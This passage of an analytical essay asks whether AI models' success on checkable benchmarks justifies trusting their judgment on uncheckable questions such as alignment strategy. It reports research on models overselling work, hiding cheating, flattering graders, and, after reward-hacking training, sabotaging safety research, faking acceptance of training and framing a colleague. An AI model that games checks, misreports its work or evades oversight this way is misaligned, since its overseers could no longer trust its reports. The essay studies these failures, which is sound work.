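| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
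| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall, experienced researchers agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance. Discussion increased agreement only when someone ended up strongly confident, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the post-discussion comparisons. Transcripts of the discussions show that about 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Another 17% came from someone misreading the proposal, which is much easier to fix.

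For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues looked for pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. Since everyone used the same five-point scale, the two proposals could answer different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they let each proposal appear at most ten times. That left 92 pairs, 74 with proposals for different questions and 18 with proposals for the same question. To estimate how well people would do on this test, they took scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the original scorer. These scores favoured the original scorer's preferred proposal 77% of the time.

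### How the models did

Each model read both proposals and the instructions the researchers had received, and estimated the probability that a particular researcher had preferred one of them. The table shows how often six of the 19 models picked the proposal the researcher had preferred. The overall figure averages each model's estimates over both orders of the proposals, with and without the motivating questions.

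| | All 92 pairs | Different questions, shown to the model | Same question, shown to the model | Same question, hidden from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |
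| Other researchers | 77% | 76% | 82% | – |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models at long tasks done on a computer, yet they did no better than chance. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 came first on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of business workflows. Opus 5 also scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently AI agents learn the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-5.6-Sol came second with 7.8%.

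Models did especially badly on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. They tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Directness was the main reason in 42% of their explanations for these pairs and 5% of those for other pairs. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. Sticking to the question is a good habit in a mathematics competition, where someone else has chosen the problem, but a strategy adviser sometimes has to say that people are asking the wrong question.

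Some of the failure may come from models giving no weight to qualities that they can apparently recognise and that researchers value. When Baig and colleagues asked models separately which proposal was more novel, the answers matched the researchers' preferences well. But novelty was not correlated with the models' own choices.

The ratings also give some evidence about how well a model produces research ideas. Of the 1,071 overall scores that the researchers gave Opus 4.6's proposals, 20 were 5s, and the average was about 2.5. The researchers knew they were rating a model's work, which may have made them harsher. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so newer models may do better.

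### What 92 pairs can show

A model that guesses on 92 pairs will get 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points, so it will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. Each model's score is likewise uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

The scores therefore don't show that Fable 5 has better judgment than Opus 5, or that Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, has better judgment than either Opus 5 or GPT-5.6-Sol. Fable 5's 60% is also hard to interpret on its own, because the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. The 19 actual scores average 52% with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would produce.

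Two results suggest that Fable 5 did better than guessing. It got 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions right. A guesser would do that well less than once in 1,000 attempts if the pairs were independent, but they aren't fully independent because many share a proposal. Fable 5 was also the only model that clearly improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. In the comparisons, its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest.

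The gap between models and people is more secure. An interval of 10 points around 60% does not reach the human figure of 77%, and the gap is wider for most of the other models. The human figure is also uncertain, ranging from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the limit of ten appearances happens to remove. The researchers had also talked to a partner before settling on their scores, while each model answered alone. Nobody has tested whether models would improve if they discussed the proposals too.

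The phrasing of the task can matter as much as the choice of model. When Baig and colleagues asked for a model's own opinion instead of a prediction about a particular researcher, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, was the newest model they tested. Companies have since released stronger models, but the test has too few pairs to detect a modest improvement in them.

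### Human agreement as the standard

Baig and colleagues use agreement with people as their measure because there is no better one for the questions that are hardest to verify. They keep only cases where people agree with each other, since the right answer would otherwise be unclear. These choices are reasonable, but they affect what a score means.

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with the same probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², because they are either both right or both wrong. If they agree 77% of the time, p is 87%. A perfect judge would therefore match the researchers' choices 87% of the time, more often than the researchers match one another. So a model with better judgment than the researchers would not score badly just because the researchers make random mistakes.

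A perfect judge would score badly if the researchers all made the same mistakes. If all ten overrated one popular technique, and this led them to label 40% of the pairs wrongly, a perfect judge would score 60%, ignoring random mistakes. Fable 5 also scored 60%, so no one could tell from the scores which was perfect. Shared mistakes are quite likely among ten people recruited from two organisations in a young field. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could raise its score considerably by predicting that person's tastes.

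Baig and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models examples of the researchers' past ratings. Some models improved, but their explanations often relied on simple rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked, so their better scores are weak evidence of research judgment.

The filtering also leaves the benchmark with only the easy cases, where at least one researcher saw a large difference and felt sure of it. Developers are more likely to want an AI system's advice on the other cases, where their own experts disagree and nobody has a standard for measuring performance.

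By the same formula, 53% agreement means that a researcher picks the better of two ordinary proposals only 62% of the time. The judgment of thoughtful human safety researchers, which is Greenblatt's standard, may therefore be little better than guessing on this task. People would probably agree more if they spent longer than ten minutes on each proposal. Carlsmith points out that because researchers disagree, a developer who wants AI systems to match the top human experts has to say whose opinion decides which work is good.

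Because the proposals are for experiments, someone could get around part of this problem by carrying out both experiments in some of the pairs and seeing which one the field learned more from. That would be expensive, and people would still argue about the result, but they would have more evidence than their first impressions.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

People who disagree about a philosophical conclusion can often agree that a particular argument is good or bad. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected short texts defending positions on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics, and wrote or generated criticisms of each. Experts rated 951 of the criticisms on how well they hit their target, whether their claims were correct and how clear they were, and gave each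 an overall score from 0 to 1.

One text presents an argument meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored it 0, 0 and 0.05, because that premise only reports what somebody believes. Another criticism is that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts scored this one 0.95 or higher. Claude Opus 4, then one of the best models, gave the first criticism 0.9.

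Cooper and colleagues calculated how often each model ranked two criticisms of the same text in the wrong order, counting an error more heavily when the experts saw a bigger difference between them. Random scores gave an error of 0.173. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, got 0.158, and GPT-5, the best, got 0.080. Newer and larger models generally did better, and the ranking matched general leaderboards. This is the clearest evidence so far that generally more capable models are also better at judging open-ended arguments.

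Letting a model reason at length before answering hardly helped. In ten comparisons of similar models with and without such reasoning, it lowered the error six times, raised it three times and made no difference once, and the changes were generally small. The researchers' best guess is that companies had trained reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it did not generalise to conceptual questions. If so, newer models are better at judging arguments because of some other part of their training. The models tested were from 2025 and earlier, and companies may since have trained reasoning on a wider range of tasks.

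One person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every criticism, so the test largely measures agreement with her. Among the longer criticisms, those the researchers wrote were almost always strong and those models wrote were usually weak, so Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could do well without understanding the arguments.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine a larger version of this dataset (1,461 criticisms) with two other tests. The ratings count for 60% of the index and the other tests for 20% each. According to Epoch AI, a model's score on the ratings is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible score would be about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy.

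Another test checks whether a model's answers to conceptual questions are consistent. For example, a model should not assign a higher probability to two claims together than to one of them alone. Nobody needs to know the right answers to run this test. A model that often fails can't be trusted on those questions, but one that passes could still be consistently wrong.

On 10 August 2026, Opus 5 scored highest on the whole index, with 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of 91. Its margin of error was 2.1 points, far smaller than on the research proposals. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5 on this index, though it did better on the research proposals and many other tests. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the limit of the argument ratings in about a year.

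Opus 5 came first here but scored at chance on the research proposals. Part of the difference may be luck, since its true accuracy on the proposals could be as high as 61%. The tasks also differ. Whether a criticism of the Aunt Dahlia argument succeeds depends almost entirely on the text, so careful reading is enough to judge it. To judge a research proposal, a model has to predict what an experiment would find and how much the answer would matter, which is mainly what the researchers disagreed about.

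### Decision theory with and without right answers

The remaining part of the index tests decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which one agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. For example, two copies of the same AI system that each have to decide whether to cooperate will probably make the same choice.

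The problems are named after a puzzle about a predictor who is nearly always right. You can take a closed box, either alone or with a second box that contains $1,000. The predictor put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the second one. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find $1 million in it. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice cannot change what is already inside. Philosophers have argued about this since the late 1960s.

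By Epoch AI's count, the newer test on these problems, DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 with no agreed answer, about which theory a model favours. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and a second expert checked every answer to the 407. Fable 5 scored 98% on those 407, where random guessing would score 40%.

Fable 5 can therefore work out almost perfectly what follows from each theory. Its score does not show whether it would choose the right theory, because the 130 questions do not count towards the score. Two models that both score 98% could still disagree about Newcomb's problem, as Hinton and LeCun disagree about AI risk. The gap that credibility transfer has to cross is particularly clear here because both kinds of question concern the same problems.

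Still, a model that can't work out a theory's consequences is unlikely to be much help in choosing between theories. Fable 5's 98% score makes it more useful for advice on decision theory than a model that scored 60% would be. It can show someone that a theory they favour has a consequence they would reject, and they can check whether the consequence follows.

### Moral reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades how AI models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas, using criteria written by 53 people with training in moral philosophy. In one dilemma, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, weighted from 3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically harmful one. Reasoning that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100, and the reverse scores 0. Another AI model judges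 which criteria the reasoning meets.

This method doesn't require anyone to know what the AI agent should do. To check that the criteria did not favour one conclusion, the researchers had two groups of experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then compared 14 models' scores with their results on four other tests, covering users' preferences, difficult questions from many fields, competition mathematics and programming. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, and the researchers concluded that mathematics and programming scores do not predict moral reasoning. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. An adviser on a safety plan would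 need the ability to weigh considerations more.

The conclusion about prediction is stronger than the data allow. With 14 models, an observed correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true value from about −0.36 to 0.67. All 14 were also recent models that can reason at length, so they may have been too similar for a correlation to show.

The choice of measurement may also explain part of the result. The researchers graded the notes that a model writes before it answers, and for some companies' models they had only summaries of these notes. Longer notes meet more criteria because they mention more. The smallest model scored best in three of the five model families, but after a correction for length the largest model came first in four of the five. Scores for the notes also correlated only loosely with scores for the final answers, which matter more to someone asking a model for advice. The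 correlation was 0.21 before the correction and 0.47 after it.

### How strong the link appears to be

Some experienced observers are more favourable. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that leading AI systems already seemed decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and that he found them helpful for thinking through conceptual questions. As a philosopher, he is a better judge of this than most people, though he was relying on his impression, not a test. He also wrote that conceptual work may be easier to automate than experimental work, because feedback doesn't depend on waiting for experiments.

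Evaluators who watched AI agents do longer pieces of work were less impressed. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that agents had significantly worse judgment than human experts but were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify.

These observations are consistent if the correlation between checkable skill and open judgment depends on the kind of judgment. For judging a written argument, the correlation is probably positive and fairly strong, since Cooper and colleagues found that models with better general scores also rated criticisms more accurately. It is not perfect, as Fable 5's lower place on their index shows.

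The correlation is probably weaker for moral reasoning. The results in *MOREBENCH* would be very unlikely if the true correlation were as high as the 0.84 that Ilić and Gignac found with multiple-choice questions. Noisy grading could account for part of the difference.

Nobody knows whether general ability carries over to choosing between research directions, the kind of judgment closest to deciding on a safety plan. The 19 models' scores on the research proposals vary no more than guesses would, so they would have almost no correlation with mathematics scores even if the true correlation were 0.9. Opus 5's 51% is therefore not proof that general ability fails to carry over, but there is also no measurement showing that it does.

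A larger test could settle part of this. Telling apart two models whose true accuracy differs by five percentage points would take nearly 800 independent pairs if the models' errors were unrelated. The 92 existing pairs took the ten researchers a total of about 90 hours of reading and discussion. At that rate, 800 pairs would take one person less than five months of work, which would cost very little compared with training a model.

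## Honesty and effort where nobody can check

Testing an AI system on a larger set of research proposals would measure how well it can judge them when it tries. A developer also needs to know whether the system does try, and whether it reports what it found, when nobody can check its answer. Similarly, Goldman's juror needs a witness who has both good eyesight and honesty, and the first doesn't guarantee the second.

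### What a checker hides

A record in checkable work shows how a system behaves when somebody catches its errors. During training, a wrong answer to a checkable problem gets no reward, so the training favours getting it right. That pressure is absent when answers can't be checked. Similarly, exam marks can't show whether a student who works honestly in supervised exams also does so at home.

A list of published proofs can be even less informative than exam marks. One system might always try to prove a theorem properly, while another first tries ten times to slip a false argument past Lean and finds a real proof after Lean rejects all ten. Anyone who sees only the accepted proofs can't tell the two systems apart, because the evidence of dishonesty is in the rejected attempts.

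People who assess a human colleague usually also have the separate evidence of good faith that Carlsmith describes. They may have seen the colleague report an embarrassing result that nobody else would have found, and they know how much a reputation for fraud would harm the colleague. A lifetime of experience with people also gives them a rough idea of how someone who cuts corners in one place behaves in another. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems. A model may be careful at one kind of task and careless at another because its developers graded the two differently.

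### How training can reward looking good

Reward hacking requires only a gap between what a grader rewards and what the developer wants. Suppose a developer trains a model to review safety plans, and people grade the reviews. One plan rests on ten assumptions, two of which are very hard to assess. Sometimes the model writes a candid review that assesses eight assumptions and admits it could not assess the other two. Graders find this slightly disappointing and give it 0.8 out of 1. At other times the model writes a polished review that omits the two hard assumptions and concludes that the plan is sound. Graders who miss the omission give this review 1, and those who notice it give 0.

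If graders notice the omission with probability c, the polished review earns 1 − c on average, so it beats the candid one whenever c is below 20%. Graders who can run a program or check a proof will nearly always notice a missing part, so training favours candour there. Graders with ten minutes and no way to test the plan might notice 5% of the time, in which case the polished review earns 0.95 on average and training favours the omission. A model can therefore learn to be candid only where people can check its work, without anyone intending it.

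A training algorithm that scales each score by the spread of scores in its group can also magnify a small advantage. Suppose the model writes four polished reviews and four candid ones, and the graders miss all four omissions. The polished reviews score 1.0 and the candid ones 0.8, so the average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Each polished review then gets +1 and each candid one −1, the same as if the graders had given the candid reviews only 0.5.

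Flattery can develop in the same way. Some graders already have an opinion of the plan, and people tend to judge evidence in favour of their own side. If reviews that agree with the grader score even slightly higher, the model learns to look for signs of what its reader thinks and to agree. Developers who ask such a model about their own plan get their own opinion back, better written, and may mistake it for confirmation. A record of proofs gives no warning of this, because flattery can't affect whether Lean accepts a proof.

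### Reports from hard-to-check work

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt reported that leading models already behaved somewhat like the model that writes polished reviews. He described them overselling their work, playing down problems, and stopping early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

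In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model presented the old versions as a feature, kept for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had restructured the program, it admitted that it hadn't.

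In another case, several AI agents had separately tried to improve a score, and he asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was blatant cheating, which was why it scored so well. The merging model didn't mention this, but confirmed it as soon as he asked. On some kinds of task he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, though he is unsure how widely that applies.

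The models' ready admissions are partly reassuring, since Greenblatt did not see them tell clear, deliberate lies. But the admissions also suggest that a model often left out important information it had. A developer who receives advice on a safety plan would have to know which question to ask to get that information.

Greenblatt found that having a second AI system review the work could help, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer even when he had told it to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Its ratings could also be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, because runs that cheated looked better despite accomplishing less. This is a problem for the experiments that use an AI judge to score open-ended answers.

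He thinks the main cause is the way companies grade hard-to-check tasks during training, and he doubts that the models were following a hidden plan. He also noticed that models seemed to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks, and he suspects this has partly separate causes. The lack of effort would be worse for alignment advice than the overselling, since much of that advice is conceptual.

This evidence is mostly one researcher's experience with two models, without a control group or a count of how often each problem occurred. Greenblatt acknowledges that his use is unusual, because he gives models very hard tasks and leaves them to work alone for long periods. Some of his examples may also show a lack of ability rather than dishonesty. He does cite one measurement, in which Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after clear instructions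 not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

Models have also changed since then. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work. Uncheckable alignment questions are tasks of this kind.

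Commenters on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reported mixed experiences. One complained that several times a week Opus 4.6 blamed newly failing tests on older faults, almost never checking whether this was true. Another found that Opus 4.7, released days after the essay, was better at finishing whole tasks. A third remarked that many people still don't trust AI systems to criticise their work honestly, so they pretend somebody else wrote it.

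A researcher at an AI company accepted Greenblatt's description and concluded that such behaviour was more common than they had thought. But they objected that people count each new fault against AI systems and forget the faults that never appeared. They argued that current models do not persistently pursue harmful goals or scheme against their developers, and generally admit mistakes when asked. A few years ago, many people thought that models this capable might behave worse.

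Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, worried more about a system that tries hard but is not good enough. People can notice overselling even on fairly easy tasks, so developers have a chance to correct it. An honest system that makes subtle mistakes about alignment would produce solutions that look right to people and to itself.

### When cheating spreads to other tasks

If conduct carried over from one kind of task to another, people could learn about a system's behaviour on uncheckable questions from its behaviour on checkable ones. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of whether conduct carries over. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes its design. The Anthropic team told models about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in their instructions or in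 documents added to their training data. The team then trained the models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those cheats worked, and finally tested them on unrelated scenarios.

The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, and pretended to accept their training while reasoning about harmful goals. Two other teams have since repeated the experiment on openly available models.

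In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The instructions mentioned two ways to cheat, one of which was to end the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time.

Jose and Stastny then placed the models in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, the model is a trading assistant at a financial firm. It learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model has a chance to invent a violation. Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misbehaviour into one score. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, and the five cheating runs ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. There was no such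 increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

Instructions that described cheating as acceptable in this case prevented the spread. The models still cheated, but they misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny think that ordinary training text links cheating with bad conduct in general, so a model that learns one picks up the other. Permission to cheat would break that link, because the model is then doing what its developers asked.

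They also tried to teach this attitude in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than before, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. A developer who had interviewed this model would have wrongly concluded that the lesson had worked. A system's stated values are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave after further training.

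Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that the spread is unreliable. They trained four models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families and tested them on six kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows some of the runs that learned to cheat.

| Model | How it learned about cheating | Average misbehaviour rate over six tests | Rate of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 4.0% | 18% |
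| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

The 65% figure is alarming, but most of the misbehaviour in that run came from this one scenario. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest of the four models, learned to cheat from its instructions with hardly any increase in misbehaviour. The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jose and Stastny report that the other team found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable.

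*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating also spread robustly to kinds of checkable task the models had not practised. It argues that otherwise well-behaved models can start cheating when the grading is flawed and the training pushes hard enough. A model that cheats therefore need not have begun with bad values, and a clean record may only mean that a model has not yet met a flawed test.

### How much a good or bad record should count

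These results suggest that cheating in checkable work is strong evidence against trusting a system elsewhere, and that a clean record is weaker evidence for trusting it. Whether this is right depends on how often trustworthy and untrustworthy systems would each cheat in checkable work.

Here, a system is untrustworthy if it cuts corners or misleads people where nobody can check. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a system is untrustworthy, and that a trustworthy system would visibly cheat during testing only 2% of the time, perhaps by misreading its instructions. The table shows how the developer's estimate should change.

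| Chance that an untrustworthy system visibly cheats during testing | Chance that the system is untrustworthy, if it cheats | Chance that the system is untrustworthy, if its record is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 42% |
| 60% | 97% | 29% |
| 90% | 98% | 9% |

In the top row, 30 of every 100 untrustworthy systems cheat, compared with 2 of every 100 trustworthy ones. Untrustworthy systems therefore account for 30 of the 32 cheats (94%) but also for 70 of the 168 clean records (42%), so cheating is much stronger evidence than a clean record. In the bottom row, a clean record is also strong evidence, because almost every untrustworthy system would have been caught cheating.

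Cheating on tasks that can be checked is sometimes only weak evidence of how a system behaves elsewhere. Jose and Stastny's models cheated nearly all the time after receiving permission, and then behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated. GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat without permission, and its behavior elsewhere also hardly changed. If trustworthy systems cheated 20% of the time and untrustworthy ones 30%, catching a system cheating would raise the probability that it is untrustworthy only from 50% to 60%. A developer should therefore ask what the instructions allowed, because cheating that a system concealed from someone who had forbidden it is much stronger evidence of untrustworthiness than cheating on a badly written test.

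A long clean record is strong evidence of honesty if the system behaves the same way on every task. A system that cheated on a random 1% of tasks, for example, would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 without cheating. But if training has taught a system to be candid wherever graders can check, as in the example of the safety reviews, it could complete a million checked tasks cleanly and still mislead people on the others. Fixing a known fault can create a similar gap. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour so that it appears only in certain contexts.

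The AI company researcher is still right that good conduct should count, but how much depends on what people expected beforehand. Greenblatt replied that he had put the chance of scheming at this level of ability at only about 2%, so not seeing it barely changed his view. Someone who had expected a lot of scheming should change their view more.

How reassuring it is to find no evidence of scheming also depends on whether people would have noticed it. Another participant guessed that if AI systems were scheming by the time they did all AI research, people would have conclusive evidence of it only half the time. By that guess, finding no such evidence would halve the odds of scheming. A developer who began with a 20% estimate would lower it to 11%, which is worthwhile reassurance but not enough to hand over safety work.

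### Willingness to say "I don't know"

An honest adviser also has to admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers divided by all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined. A model that got 30 questions wrong, declined 70 and answered the rest correctly would have a rate of 30%.

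In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra is not a weak model, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, tied for first place on the firm's general index in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Claude Fable 5.1, which answered the highest share of questions correctly (68%), guessed even more often. The firm's overall score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, so that equal numbers of each give 0. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1's score of 46 means that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, or about 69% of those it didn't answer correctly. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got only about 59% right but less than 5% wrong, and it came first overall with 54.

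At the other extreme, Artificial Analysis had earlier listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. So we can't assume that a model, strong or weak, will decline when it should. The companies' positions have changed too. In the first results, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead mainly to its low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. This suggests the rate depends on how a company trains its models, though Artificial Analysis has also changed the questions since then.

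Guessing matters more as questions get harder. The table shows how often an adviser's answers would be right at the two rates, assuming it answers every question it knows and all its guesses are wrong.

| Share of questions the adviser knows | Answers that are right, at a 4% rate | Answers that are right, at a 59% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 72% |
| 30% | 91% | 42% |
| 10% | 74% | 16% |

If advisers know the answers to few questions about alignment strategy, their situation is closer to the bottom row than the top. In that row, an adviser that knows 10% of the answers and seldom guesses gives more reliable answers than one that knows 30% and guesses often, but a developer choosing by knowledge alone would pick the one that knows more.

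A high rate does not prove dishonesty, because a model may sincerely treat a false answer as true. The rates also come from factual questions, where a model can learn which kinds of fact it tends to get wrong. Nobody corrects it in the same way on strategy, so a model that declines obscure legal questions may still be confident about a safety plan. Declining is also seldom the most useful response to a strategic question. A developer who has to decide this year needs the adviser's best estimate and an honest account of how uncertain it is.

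## Using checkable questions to calibrate trust on uncheckable ones

People have sometimes been right to trust a source on things they could not check because it had been reliable on things they could check. The telescope is a well-known example, and the way people came to trust it suggests how a developer might test an AI adviser.

### Galileo's telescope

In March 1610 Galileo announced that four moons circle Jupiter. They were visible only through a telescope, an instrument invented less than two years earlier, and the specks of light beside the planet might have been flaws in the glass. Martin Horky, an assistant to the Bologna astronomer Antonio Magini, watched Galileo demonstrate the telescope that spring. *Martin Horky*, a short biography from Florence's museum of the history of science (IMSS), reports that Horky and Magini both thought the moons were an optical illusion. Horky also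 complained that some familiar stars looked double through the telescope. This was a fair objection, since people could see the error for themselves.

*Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy* (Magnus, 2003) describes how Galileo began his defence of the telescope by pointing it at a distant building, so that anyone could compare the view through it with what they saw after walking closer. Once the telescope had passed this test in Italy, nobody worried that it might fail in London or Amsterdam. But people could still doubt what it showed in the sky, because many scholars believed that the heavens never changed and followed different rules from the Earth.

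Galileo made the difference between Earth and sky matter less. Through the telescope, ordinary people could see details, both on buildings and in the sky, that only the sharp-eyed could see without it. He also listed changes in the heavens, which undermined the belief that the heavens were unlike the Earth.

Galileo did little to help others see the moons, according to Biagioli in *Replication or Monopoly?*, because he was afraid that rival astronomers would make the next discoveries before him. He sent telescopes to princes and cardinals but gave Kepler only excuses. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no background in astronomy, built his own telescope and saw the moons by May. Kepler saw them in late summer with a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. The Jesuit mathematicians in Rome confirmed them in December, using instruments from Santini and their own members.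 Biagioli treats this as the end of the dispute, nine months after Galileo's announcement.

Galileo's secrecy meant that most of these confirmations relied on lenses made by others, such as Santini, which made them better evidence because a flaw in Galileo's own lenses would not have appeared in theirs. Agreement between today's leading AI systems is weaker evidence because they learned from much the same text and may share the same errors.

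### When to trust a method past the point where people can check it

The philosopher Philip Kitcher turned this episode into a general argument in *Real Realism* (2001), a defence of belief in things that nobody can observe directly. Magnus reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that a method gives right answers up to and along the blurry boundary between what people can check without it and what they cannot. The second is that people's reasons for expecting the boundary to affect the method are mistaken. Kitcher thinks that if both are true, people should trust the method beyond the boundary too.

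Bas van Fraassen, the sceptic Kitcher most wants to answer, contrasts looking through a microscope with seeing a tree reflected in water. Someone who sees the reflection can turn round, look at the tree, and learn how the two are related, but someone who sees a single-celled organism through a microscope cannot also look at it directly. Van Fraassen thinks people may reasonably suspend judgment about whether such organisms exist, though he does not call belief in them irrational.

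Magnus thinks this sceptic can fairly ask for more than Kitcher offers. Having no reason to think a method will fail beyond the boundary is different from having a reason to think it will work there. He therefore adds a third premise, that people need some positive reason to expect success to carry over.

Telescopes and microscopes meet this demand because the same instrument works the same way on things we can check and things we can't. Magnus borrows an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which technicians make a visible metal grid and then use photography to make smaller and smaller copies. The smallest are invisible to the naked eye, but under a microscope they look the way we know they should. Scientists can then check an electron microscope against a light microscope on objects that both can show. Because they check each instrument against the one before it, no step requires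 much trust.

Suárez (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Galilean Strategy, and Representation*, also accepts this way of arguing, though he rejects the fuller theory that Kitcher builds on it. Magnus accepts it in some cases, but not when Kitcher uses it to argue that successful scientific theories are probably true. Because success can come from a false belief, as when someone gives up smoking because they think evil aliens will punish them for it, Kitcher counts only success at predicting and controlling things, across many cases, in tasks where a small error leads to failure. Magnus replies that a microscope is one object, but successful theories have nothing comparable in common, so success in one area is no reason to expect truth in another.

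An AI system's record in mathematics easily meets Kitcher's restrictions, since a single wrong step can ruin a proof. The system has the same parameters when it writes a strategy memo, but it may not work in the same way. A telescope bends light by the same law wherever it points, while a model may draw on very different parts of its training for a proof and for a memo.

The bigger difference is that people in 1610 had bad reasons for thinking a telescope would stop working when pointed at the sky, whereas there are good reasons for thinking an AI system may change where checking stops. Developers can reliably reward right answers only where they can recognise them, and an AI system, unlike a telescope, might notice that nobody can check its work. Galileo's argument therefore does not justify going from trusting an AI system's proofs to trusting it on alignment strategy. It is still worth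 copying his method by gathering evidence on questions that people can only just check.

### Borrowing trust from a field that people can test

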